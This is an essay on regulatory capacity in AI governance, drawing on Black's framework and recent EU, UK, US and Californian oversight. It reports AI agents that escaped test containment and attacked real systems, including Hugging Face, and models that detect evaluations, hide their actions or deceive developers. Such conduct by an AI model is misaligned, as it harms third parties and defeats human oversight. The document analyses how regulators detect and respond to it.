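# Regulatory capacity in AI governance: the information, expertise, authority, legitimacy and organisation that regulators need

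## What AI regulators do and who they are

AI regulation holds the people who build and use artificial intelligence to rules that serve a public purpose, such as safety or fair treatment. Governments do most of it through laws and agencies, but standards committees, private testers and the companies themselves also do some. Much of the recent work concerns frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. One of their models can write software, answer a medical question and search a computer network for weak points, so agencies set up to regulate a single industry, such as medicines or banking, are not well suited to regulating it.

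A regulator's work can be divided into three functions: setting standards, gathering information and changing behaviour. Julia Black (2003) drew this distinction in *Mapping the Contours of Contemporary Financial Services Regulation*, a study of the British system. Setting standards means deciding what the rules are for and what a company must do or avoid. Gathering information means finding out what the company is doing and what its products can do. Changing behaviour means getting the company to act differently when it falls short of the standard.

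One body need not set standards, gather information and change behaviour all by itself. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group that writes standards for banks, is Black's example of a highly effective standard-setter. It can also learn a fair amount about what happens in its members' markets. But it controls nothing that a national government needs, so it relies on pressure from other countries to get its standards adopted. Changing behaviour also does not always require punishment. Black notes that British firms named the reputational harm from a published money-laundering finding as a key reason to comply.

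### The points at which a regulator can act

Training a model is a very long computation that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model handles text and code well. It largely determines what the model can do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that every product built on a model inherits its capabilities, and that nobody can see their full range by looking at one product. This is the case for regulating the model itself as well as its uses. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, includes rules for general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Some duties begin before a model is finished. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a company must notify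 the Commission once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models.

The next step is evaluation, although in practice developers also evaluate models during training. An evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. To evaluate hacking ability, testers might build a practice network with known flaws, give the model the usual hacking tools and see how far into the network it gets. Outsiders can run the same kind of test if the developer chooses to give them access or a law requires it to.

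Testing carries its own risks. According to Schwab and colleagues, two frontier developers and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, each published accounts in July 2026 of AI agents acting against real systems and people without permission during capability tests. An agent is a model set up to carry out tasks with little supervision. UK AISI alone counted nineteen such events across ten test runs. A regulator that waits until a product goes on sale will miss incidents of this kind.

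It may also miss internal use, when a company's staff work with a model that is not yet available to the public. They may use it to write code or help with research, possibly for months, and it may have access to the company's computers. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists weak controls on training, containment and internal use among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety.

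Release is when people outside the company get access to the model, and what a regulator can do afterwards depends heavily on the form it takes. A company can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. The company can then watch for misuse, tighten its filters or switch the model off, and a regulator can still intervene, for instance by requiring the company to report serious incidents or withdraw the model. Alternatively, the company can publish the weights for anyone to download, which is called an "open-weight" release. Neither the company nor a government can then recall the copies, so the committee wants stronger safeguards for what it calls irreversible release.

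### One release, followed through

Suppose a frontier developer finishes training a model and finds, in its own evaluations, that the model can break into ordinary company networks better than most professionals. The company plans a hosted release next month. Security teams are eager to use the model to find flaws in their own networks, and criminals would like to use it to break into them.

Someone first has to set a standard for how much hacking ability is too much for general release and which safeguards would make it acceptable. EU law does part of this. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must address a list of large-scale risks, including cyber offence. Most of these providers have also signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to do so. Britain has no equivalent,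 and the Commons committee listed the missing definitions of harm and acceptable risk first among its ten gaps.

In the United States, the federal standard for testing AI models' hacking abilities is voluntary. The White House finalised it in August 2026, weeks after rogue agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date when it announced the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An unpublished standard may still guide the companies that agree to follow it, but nobody else can tell whether a particular release met it.

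Regulators also need information about the model. The developer has its test results, but an outsider starts with nothing. In the EU, officials can request the documents and access to the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, stress that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. This arrangement has worked better than that description might suggest, and they credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. However, the developer in the imagined case could refuse access, or offer three days when the testers need three weeks.

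If the testers do get access and find the safeguards easy to get round, the company might repair them, limit the model to vetted security firms for a while, or disagree with the testers and release the model on schedule. If the company does release it, the European Commission could require the company to reduce the risk, fine it, or have the model restricted or withdrawn. A British minister could appeal publicly to developers, as Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, did in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) records his message: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." Such an appeal can work on a company that cares about its standing with the government, but it gives the government no recourse against a company that is determined to go ahead.

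In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, an American platform for AI development (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The EU's rules for general-purpose models had applied for almost a year by then, and companies were already in technical talks with European Commission officials about how they handled severe risks. But the Commission's powers to investigate, order corrections and impose fines began only on 2 August, some days after the incident. So for a year the EU had rules and received information from companies, but had little power to compel a company that broke the rules or withheld information.

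### The regulators

A regulator, in the legal sense, is a body that has both a legal duty to enforce rules and some legal power to do so. For the most advanced AI models in Europe, that body is the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. It can demand technical documentation, run its own evaluations and impose penalties. It is also responsible for promoting the development and adoption of AI across the EU, according to the European Commission's profile *European AI Office*.

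National authorities handle most of the rest of the AI Act. The law distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is roughly the finished product that someone builds with a model. Member states are responsible for the rules on systems, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. If a software firm built the imagined hacking model into a network-security product, a national regulator could have some authority over the product, while the AI Office would deal with the model's developer. *Article 70* of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires every member state to have at least one market surveillance authority, which polices systems, and at least one notifying authority, which oversees the organisations that certify systems. Many states were late to designate these authorities, and by 17 June 2026, according to the tracking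 website artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine had designated both kinds, twelve had completed part of the process and six had designated none.

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Office, but two states have passed their own laws. California's Senate Bill 53, of 2025, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Their developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue violators. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, provides for an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither state licenses models, so the imagined developer would not need a permit from either to release its model.

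China comes closer to requiring approval before release. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, requires a security assessment and registration before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The agency's background is in policing online content, so its AI rules focus heavily on the content that services show users.

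### The bodies that test or advise

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best known of the public testing bodies. It describes itself as a research organisation that tests leading AI systems before and after their release and informs governments about what it learns. It now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The Commons committee stated that "AISI is not a regulator", though outsiders sometimes take it for one. The committee added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety.

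The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called CAISI until autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, so the centre's remit is broader than its new name suggests. CAISSI sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is the industry's main contact point in government, makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also has the task, unusual for a safety tester, of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American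 technology by foreign governments.

CAISSI does help set standards, though the imagined developer would not have to follow them. In late 2026 NIST was seeking public comment on the centre's draft guidance for evaluating "uplift", roughly the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task. The centre has also issued recommended practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

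Some evaluators are private. METR, an American nonprofit, is known for measuring the length and difficulty of tasks a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research, which began in London, looks for signs that a model deceives its developers or pursues aims they did not give it. Both work with frontier developers by agreement and hold no public power, though they may well know more about a given model than most governments do.

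Bodies that can test but cannot enforce are common elsewhere too. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer, and found that almost every evaluation body there lacks the power to act on its findings. Outside the EU, none of the twenty places a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Legal power would not be enough, though. An agency might have the legal right to demand the hacking model but employ nobody who could test it. Or it might test the model well, but the company, the courts or the public might reject its judgement. Black calls what such an agency lacks regulatory capacity. The practical question for every body named above is what it needs to do its job, and what happens when it lacks it.

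## What regulatory capacity means

Under Black's definition, a body has regulatory capacity when it has or could acquire the resources needed to regulate, and when conditions make it likely to use them for the regulatory goal. That goal may be vague or contradictory. For instance, the EU's AI Office must both enforce safety rules on AI companies and promote AI adoption.

Regulatory capacity also depends on the conditions in which regulators work. A laboratory of excellent testers adds little to regulation if its only funder would close it after an unwelcome finding. Lodge and Mennicken (2017), in *Capacity in regulation*, count political, legal and financial uncertainty among the obstacles to building capacity. They think a well-equipped regulatory system is very unlikely to exist where companies can undo any decision by appealing to politicians, or delay it for years in court.

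Black counts potential resources as well as actual ones. An agency with funding for engineers it has not yet hired has potential expertise, which matters for planning next year's work but does not help the agency test a model this month.

### The resources

Black lists six resources: information, expertise, money, authority and legitimacy, strategic position, and organisational capacity.

Information is knowledge of a particular case, such as a model's test results or a company's incident logs. Expertise is the skill to interpret that information. An agency may receive a long safety report but have nobody who can judge whether the tests in it were hard enough, while a university researcher who could easily judge this never sees the report.

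Money pays for staff, equipment and investigations, so a regulator short of money soon runs short of other resources too. Black's main case is the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated most of British finance when she was writing. Banks paid far more than the FSA did, which widened the gap in expertise between them. When investment banking later contracted, the FSA found it easier to recruit and keep good people, although it had done nothing to cause the change.

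Strategic position means control over something the regulated company needs. The FSA had it because firms needed its permission to do investment business. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank have it over countries that need their loans, but have much less of it over other countries.

Organisational capacity is the ability to do things reliably, such as passing information between teams or treating similar companies alike. It is hard to judge from outside. Black made only general remarks about the FSA's organisational capacity because nobody had yet studied the agency's workings in enough detail.

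Authority and legitimacy should be separated, although Black treats them as a single resource. Authority is the recognised right to give directions, in law or in practice. Legitimacy is acceptance, or justified acceptance, of a body's right to regulate. A parliament can empower an agency to order a model off the market, but it cannot make developers, courts or the public regard the order as fair. The remedies also differ, since an agency short of legal authority needs legislation, while one short of acceptance may need a better record or a fairer procedure. Black comes close to this distinction when she observes that the FSA's legal standing could partly make up for a lack of acceptance among the firms and consumers it dealt with.

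### Different jobs, different resources

Setting standards, gathering information and changing behaviour draw on different resources. In Black's view, an international standard-setter depends most on expertise, authority and legitimacy, and almost as much on information. The Basel Committee has all four. Its authority at first came from its members' knowledge of banking. It later began consulting countries outside its membership, including poorer ones, and they became more willing to accept its standards.

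The Basel Committee lacks a strategic position. The IMF and the World Bank are in nearly the opposite situation. Black thought them poorly placed to write standards because they lacked expertise in areas such as corporate governance and insolvency. But they could send staff to assess a country's regulators, and they had leverage over borrowers. In 1999 they began checking how well countries followed standards written by several international bodies, including the committee. This gave the committee some help with enforcement but no new power of its own.

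Black uses "enrolment" to mean bringing another actor's resources into a regulatory system. A law may require it, as when banks must report suspicious transactions, or two agencies may sign an agreement to share information. The FSA also relied informally on trade associations to tell their members what it expected, and it sometimes counted on insurers or rating agencies to keep firms careful without any agreement.

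Regulators can also borrow capacity from one another. *Common regulatory capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie and colleagues, 2022) examines whether British regulators saw a need to pool knowledge and resources to deal with AI. *Regulatory Capacity and Networked Governance* (Scott and Brown), based on interviews with regulators, officials and industry bodies, most of them Irish, argues that organisations use networks to gain access to others' capacity. For example, a national regulator might cite a European network's view to strengthen its position against a company or a ministry.

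A regulator that relies on someone else's resources may not notice when they fail. Each British life insurer had to have an "appointed actuary", who valued the company's obligations and certified the results. The actuary had expertise, and the law added access to information and a secure position inside the company. Regulators relied on this work to avoid carrying out detailed investigations themselves. At Equitable Life, which ran into severe difficulties in 2000, the role had been combined with a senior executive post, which removed the independence that regulators were counting on.

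The FSA responded with plans to move the actuary's duties to the board of directors. Black thought this would lose a valuable regulatory actor. She suggested having an outsider review the actuary's work and barring the actuary from certain executive jobs. Her remedy follows from the two-part definition, because the actuaries still had their expertise and it was the conditions under which they used it that needed repair.

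### When the conditions are wrong

Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, score highly on almost every resource. They have information, expertise and a reputation among investors. They also have a strategic position, because a poor rating can damage a company's standing in the market. The Basel Committee was proposing to let banks use these ratings to calculate how much capital to hold against their loans.

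Black reports several reasons for doubt. Rating agencies tend to raise ratings in good times and lower them in recessions. Banks that followed the ratings would therefore hold smaller reserves in a boom and have to build them up in a slump, the reverse of what financial economists recommend. An official role might also change the agencies' incentives and make them too lenient, in which case their potential capacity would never become actual capacity.

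There was also a risk of misunderstanding. The FSA criticised one rating agency for using the FSA's risk assessment of a firm in the agency's credit rating. The assessment measured the danger that a firm posed to the FSA's objectives, so a large firm could score as high-risk because its failure would do more damage, even if its finances were sound. Black points out that the FSA could then have used the mistaken rating in its next assessment of the same firm. Anyone who relies on someone else's measurement, including an AI evaluation, needs to know what it measured.

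Stock exchanges had a different problem. They had long set rules for their members, monitored trading and disciplined rule-breakers. Then electronic platforms began to offer trading in the same investments, and the exchanges lost their near-monopoly and with it much of their strategic position. Some members ran rival platforms and were reluctant to cooperate with a competitor, which weakened the exchanges' authority. Many exchanges were also changing from member-owned bodies into ordinary companies that had to satisfy shareholders. They may have known as much about trading as before, but they had become less dependable as regulators. The London Stock Exchange lost its official role in administering the rules for listing companies.

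Black concludes that an assessment of capacity may be out of date as soon as it is made. She also found that British law once provided no way to correct a wrong assessment. The FSA's predecessor had no legal authority to make an exchange act differently, although market participants and outsiders expected it to step in.

### Where the idea comes from

Black's approach belongs to a body of work on "regulatory space", Leigh Hancher and Michael Moran's 1989 metaphor for the range of issues open to public regulation and the organisations that occupy it. Hancher and Moran argue in *La organización del espacio regulativo* (2002), the authorised translation of their essay, that large companies are never merely subject to regulation. They hold much of the technical knowledge, and regulation often cannot succeed without them. One should therefore ask which organisations are inside the space, which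 are outside, and what each can bargain with. Hancher and Moran think habit decides much of this, since large organisations follow routines that admit some groups and exclude others.

Scott (2001), in *Analysing Regulatory Space*, extended the metaphor by focusing on resources. Information, wealth, organisation and legal authority are spread among public and private bodies, so regulators and companies have to negotiate, even where the law describes one as giving orders to the other. Scott cites the example of New Zealand, where the government privatised its telephone company without setting up a dedicated telecoms regulator. An official investigation concluded that the company had in effect become the market's regulator.

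Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, sorted the resources of government into four kinds. Page and McLean (2025), in *Christopher Hood*, describe them as nodality (being well placed to give and receive information), authority, treasure (money and what it buys) and organisation. A government can use each to find things out or to change what people do. With authority, for example, it can demand a developer's test results or order the developer to withdraw a model. With treasure, it can pay for an independent test or subsidise safer products.

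Hood's list overlaps heavily with Black's, and he also ties authority to legitimacy. *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017), a guide from the International Public Policy Association (IPPA), describes his "authority" as the legitimate power to command or prohibit. But he does not list strategic position separately, and he includes skills under organisation. More importantly, his scheme is a classification of what a government has available. It has no counterpart to Black's conditions, so it does not indicate whether the government is likely to use what it has. Page and McLean record that Hood expected the scheme to have little practical use beyond helping people make sense of complexity.

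### Capacity and its neighbours

Regulatory capacity is the ability to use regulatory tools, such as fines, codes of practice and disclosure rules, effectively. Two countries can adopt the same tools and get very different results. For example, a rule that makes developers publish their evaluations is of limited use until somebody can read them critically.

Regulatory capacity also differs from state capacity. Public Policy Forum (2024), a Canadian think tank, takes state capacity to mean a government's ability to raise taxes, maintain order and provide public goods. A state may do all of this well and still have nobody who can evaluate an AI model. Conversely, a private body such as METR has some regulatory capacity.

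Legal power is one resource among several, and it can be weak on its own. Scott's example is Oftel, which Britain set up in 1984 to regulate telecommunications. Oftel could enforce the licence of British Telecom (BT), the former state monopoly, but in the early years BT largely decided what the licence meant. BT changed its behaviour when it thought it had broken a condition, but when it disagreed, Oftel had little or no prospect of enforcing its own view. BT had more information and better professional support, and had helped make the rules that governed it more complex and harder to enforce. The government kept the power to license competitors and still owned nearly half of BT's shares, which gave the Treasury a reason to want BT to prosper. More generally, Lodge and Mennicken observe that regulators with similar legal powers have performed quite differently.

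Political will is harder to separate from capacity, because it is partly one of Black's conditions. A minister who wants strict oversight cannot produce it without testers and legal powers, but an agency with both may achieve little under a minister who does not want it to act. On Black's definition, this minister has reduced the agency's capacity even though it has lost no staff. A protected budget and a legal duty to act reduce this effect by making the agency less dependent on any one minister's wishes.

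Some scholars define regulatory capacity without reference to resources. *Even Giants* (2022) defines it as a jurisdiction's "ability to formulate, monitor, and enforce" market rules. Bach and Newman (2007) use the concept to help explain why Europe has so much influence over global rules, since they do not think market size can account for it. Such a definition is convenient for comparing jurisdictions but less useful to a government whose regulator is failing, because it does not distinguish a shortage of engineers from a lack of legal power.

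### Three imagined AI regulators

Suppose again that a developer plans to release a model that can break into company networks, and one of three agencies must oversee it.

An agency that can impose large fines but employs no engineers can punish a missed deadline or a missing document, because a lawyer can spot those. It can also demand the developer's test results, but it cannot tell whether the testers seriously tried to get round the safeguards. Its threats may still have some effect. Scott describes British inspectors who got a good deal of compliance by bluffing, because the companies they visited knew little about the law. But a frontier developer has lawyers and knows the model far better than the agency does, so the agency is likely to end up in the same position as Oftel with BT.

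Another agency has excellent engineers but no legal powers, much like the UK's AI Security Institute. If the developer grants it access, it can learn a great deal about the model, and the developer may well fix the flaws it finds. But its capacity to gather information depends on the developer's consent, and a company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse.

The third agency has the engineers and the powers to test the model, order repairs and impose a fine, but the law forbids it to publish anything. It starts with all of Black's resources, yet it cannot use the fear of a published finding to make companies comply. That fear can be a strong motive, as it was for British firms under the money-laundering rules. Insurers and customers cannot act on findings they never see, so the agency cannot enrol them. Other developers cannot learn from its decisions what level of risk it will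 accept. In time it may also lose legitimacy, because nobody outside can check whether it treats companies fairly. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how the safeguards fail would help criminals. If the law allowed it, the agency could withhold that account and still announce that the model had failed.

Black's definition applies to all three agencies but does not rank them. The agency without engineers can punish obvious breaches, and the agency without powers can find subtle flaws, so it makes little sense to call either more capable without specifying the task.

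### Do the resources add up?

Scott and Brown describe regulatory capacity as "the sum of the resources" available for getting things done, by which they mainly mean that many different bodies hold the resources. If capacity is literally a sum, an agency that scores 9 out of 10 for legal power and 1 for technical expertise has the same capacity, 10, as an agency that scores 5 for each. If each resource multiplies the effect of the other, the first agency has a capacity of 9 and the second has 25. If an agency is only as good as its weakest resource, the first has 1 and the second has 5.

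The choice affects how a government should spend its money. If resources add up, it could keep strengthening the first agency's powers and expect steady gains. In the other two cases, it would gain much more by hiring engineers.

There is evidence that one resource can partly replace another. The FSA's legal standing made up for some lack of acceptance, and the inspectors in Scott's account used their knowledge of the law to stretch limited powers. Howlett and Ramesh (2014), in *The Achilles Heel of Governance*, accept that strength in one area can offset weakness in another, but only up to a point. They argue that each way of governing has one kind of capacity it cannot do without. For governing through markets, they think it is the analytical skill of government staff, because regulating a market raises complex technical questions. They offer this as a hypothesis and do not measure the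 trade-off.

The agency without engineers could pay consultants to test the model, but Howlett and Ramesh observe that it takes considerable technical skill to write the consultants' instructions, judge their work and put it into practice. An agency with three good engineers might manage ten outside contractors well, but an agency with no engineers would have to take the contractors' word for everything.

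A regulator probably needs a minimum of each resource, which depends on the task, and can partly substitute one resource for another above that minimum. An agency needs very little engineering skill to enforce a reporting deadline but a lot to judge whether a model's safeguards work. Borrowing resources can help an agency reach the minimum if the lender cooperates. When different bodies hold the resources, they need to coordinate to use them. For example, if one body holds test results and another has the power to act on them, that power is of little use until the two communicate.

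### The objection about conditions

Black's definition can be criticised as circular. If a well-funded, expert and powerful agency fails to prevent a disaster, a defender of the definition can always say that the conditions must have been wrong, so the agency never had much capacity. If another agency succeeds, its conditions must have been right. Used this way, "capacity" just means success, so it cannot explain why an agency succeeds.

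The conditions are needed, because without them credit rating agencies would count as excellent regulators, and so would an actuary with a conflict of interest. The problem can be answered without dropping them, because an observer can identify the conditions without knowing the outcome. Anyone could have checked whether an insurer's actuary also held an executive post, or whether an exchange's members were running rival platforms. Black raised her doubts about the rating agencies while the proposal to rely on them was still under discussion. Her definition also requires only that a body is likely to use its resources well, so a capable regulator can still fail through bad luck, and a poor one can avoid scandal during a quiet decade.

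This reply works only for people who state the conditions in advance. The diagnosis that the actuaries had lost their independence came largely from inquiries held after Equitable Life was in trouble, when it was easy to see which condition had mattered. The word "potential" also allows evasion, because almost any organisation could become a good regulator under some conditions. A claim that an AI agency has capacity is therefore most useful when somebody writes it down before the agency's first hard case and specifies the job, the resources the agency has now and the conditions it depends on.

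## Information: what regulators need to know and how they find out

Information comes first on Black's list of resources, and a regulator of frontier AI usually begins with little of it. A developer that has just trained a model knows how much computing power the training took, which tests its staff ran and what went wrong. The regulator knows what the developer has told it or made public. This gap is called an information asymmetry. Disclosure can reduce it, because the company already has the facts and only has to hand them over.

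Other information does not exist yet, because even the people who train a new model do not know everything it can do. If the developer of the imagined hacking model never tried it against the control systems of a power station, a regulator could read every file the company has without learning whether the model could break into them, so somebody would have to run the test.

Rost (2026) draws a similar distinction between systems whose makers keep them secret and systems that behave differently when tested, in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a comparison of six ways of governing AI. Some American courts use COMPAS, a statistical tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend and predicts only slightly better than untrained volunteers. Its maker keeps the method secret, but any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if the company disclosed it. Frontier models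 are harder to assess because recent ones can detect a test and behave differently during it. Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this. He rated all six cases alone and offers his wider patterns as hypotheses, but this distinction does not rest on the ratings.

### What a regulator needs to know

Some of the facts regulators need are numbers, such as the amount of computing used to train a model. Without that number, an agency cannot tell whether the model crosses the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 53. A common approximation multiplies the number of weights in use by the number of tokens (the fragments of text in the training data) and then by six. A model with 10¹² weights and 2 × 10¹³ tokens would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. The agency could check this estimate against the hardware.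 If 50,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ in ninety days. The developer has both sets of figures, and a company that rents it the chips has the hardware figures.

Regulators need to know how a test was run to interpret its result. A low score on a hacking test means little unless the regulator knows which version of the model the testers used, what tools they gave it, how long they kept trying and whether the safeguards were on.

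The regulator also needs to know how well the company protects the weights from theft, how securely it confines agents during tests, and what incidents it has had, including those that hurt nobody. It also needs to know how the company's own staff use models that are not on sale. This use is easy to overlook because there are no customers to report problems.

### Access that the developer grants

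UK AISI gets most of its information about unreleased models by agreement with the developer. The developer lets the institute use a nearly finished version for a limited time, the institute tests it and reports the weaknesses it finds, and the developer decides what to fix. In November 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published results from one such test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that known tricks routinely got round the model's safeguards, but cautioned that they had done the work in a short period with limited resources.

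That experience shows why the arrangement is worth having, but also that the developer controls it. The developer chooses the model, the version, the dates and the depth of access. It can limit the testing without refusing it outright, by sending the model only a week before launch or sending a version that it later changes. The institute's findings will then be limited or out of date. Testers may never see a model that the company intends only for its own staff.

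The EU was in the same position until August 2026. Earlier that year, Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, raised questions about whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on such models. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, replied that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" once the AI Office had its full powers. Until then, what European officials could learn directly from Mythos depended on the access Anthropic offered.

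### What companies publish

Developers usually release each major model with a long document, often called a "system card", that describes the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. SB 53 makes part of this practice mandatory. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report when they release a new frontier model. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what they removed and why.

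Academics, journalists and rival companies can look for mistakes in a published document at no cost to the regulator, which they cannot do with a private report to an agency. In Black's terms, the regulator enrols them. But the company still decides which tests to run and how to describe them, and a release document does not cover a model the company never releases.

A legal duty to publish does not guarantee that developers will disclose much either. The AI Act requires them to publish a summary of their training data, but many published only cursory information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

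### The Commission's requests

When a regulator can compel information, it chooses the questions and the company has to answer them. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. He describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. All the recipients had to answer general questions. Companies whose models fall into the Act's highest tier, models "with systemic risk", got further questions about the heavier duties for that tier.

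Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how the leading laboratories stop people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some developers did not get these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

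The press accounts disagree about how many companies were asked about each topic. Euractiv wrote that the Commission asked more than thirty companies about copyright and a smaller number about security. Reuters reported, in Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), that more than thirty companies received questions about safety and security, with copyright following later. Euractiv's version fits better with Mätzler's account that only the top tier got the extra questions. Reuters also reported that Chinese companies received requests.

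The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents. OpenAI had disclosed the breach of Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had reported that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October.

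The European Commission has since described its questions in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It asked about all instances in which models breached containment, whether any affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. To answer about every breach, rather than only the widely known Hugging Face event, a company has to search its records for events it may never have noticed. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

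Outside experts helped to write the questions. The AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of sixty independent specialists, held a special meeting on the incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel can also start the process by voting, by simple majority, to send the AI Office an alert about a model. The alert allows the office to demand documents or evaluate the model, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. A regulator often does not know what to ask, and the panel's specialists may notice things its staff missed.

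By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the lawyers are right, companies would have grounds to withhold records of their most dangerous experiments, which are some of the records regulators most need.

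Even a full reply is the company's own account. The company can read a question narrowly, or truthfully say that its logs show no further breaches when those logs are poor. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, including those about computing use and test results.

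### Incident reports

A regulator's request for information can come months after an incident. Incident reporting is meant to be faster because the law requires companies to report without being asked. The AI Act and SB 53 both impose this duty, but they define reportable incidents differently.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations |
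| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so materially raises catastrophic risk |
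| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code of practice gives two to fifteen days, depending on the harm | Fifteen days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |

SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The breach of Hugging Face seems to have fallen far below that, so the duty to report it under Californian law would probably depend on whether the agent had deceived OpenAI. In Europe, the question would be whether a break-in counts as serious harm to property. OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act, as Euractiv reported, but another developer might choose not to report such a borderline case.

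Gomez and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, found that the two laws use different categories of harm. Neither "catastrophic risk" nor "critical safety incident" has a direct EU counterpart. One event can therefore trigger a report in California but not in the EU, or the reverse, so an analyst comparing the two sets of reports would not be counting the same thing.

The comparison also identified three gaps. First, there is no mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. If the same flaw let agents escape from ten test networks and do a little damage each time, the company could treat each escape as too small to report. Second, there is no duty to report near misses, such as an agent that escapes from its test network but does not reach anyone's system because an engineer happens to be watching. Third, neither a company nor an official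 can escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. If someone copies a model's weights, the incident might look minor at first, but nobody can get the copies back.

Other industries have learned a lot from small failures. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) cites incident reporting in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as a model. The document announces a brief by the panel, a group of forty experts that the UN General Assembly set up. In medicine, the American regulator, the FDA, keeps a database of adverse events with medical devices. One report of a faulty pump may mean little, but fifty reports of the same fault suggest a bad design. The panel doubts that these practices will be enough for AI, partly because current training methods can produce agents that hide what they do. If a company's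 monitoring misses an incident as a result, the company cannot report it.

Among the smaller AI powers that Schwab and colleagues mapped, those outside the EU usually place the duty to report incidents on the business that uses an AI product, through a channel that the government built for another purpose. A bank might report an outage to its financial supervisor while a hospital reports a similar one to a health agency, and neither agency would learn that the same model was behind both. Public databases partly make up for this. The AI Incident Database, which draws mostly on press coverage, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, though some of that rise may come from closer press attention.

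### Insiders and outside observers

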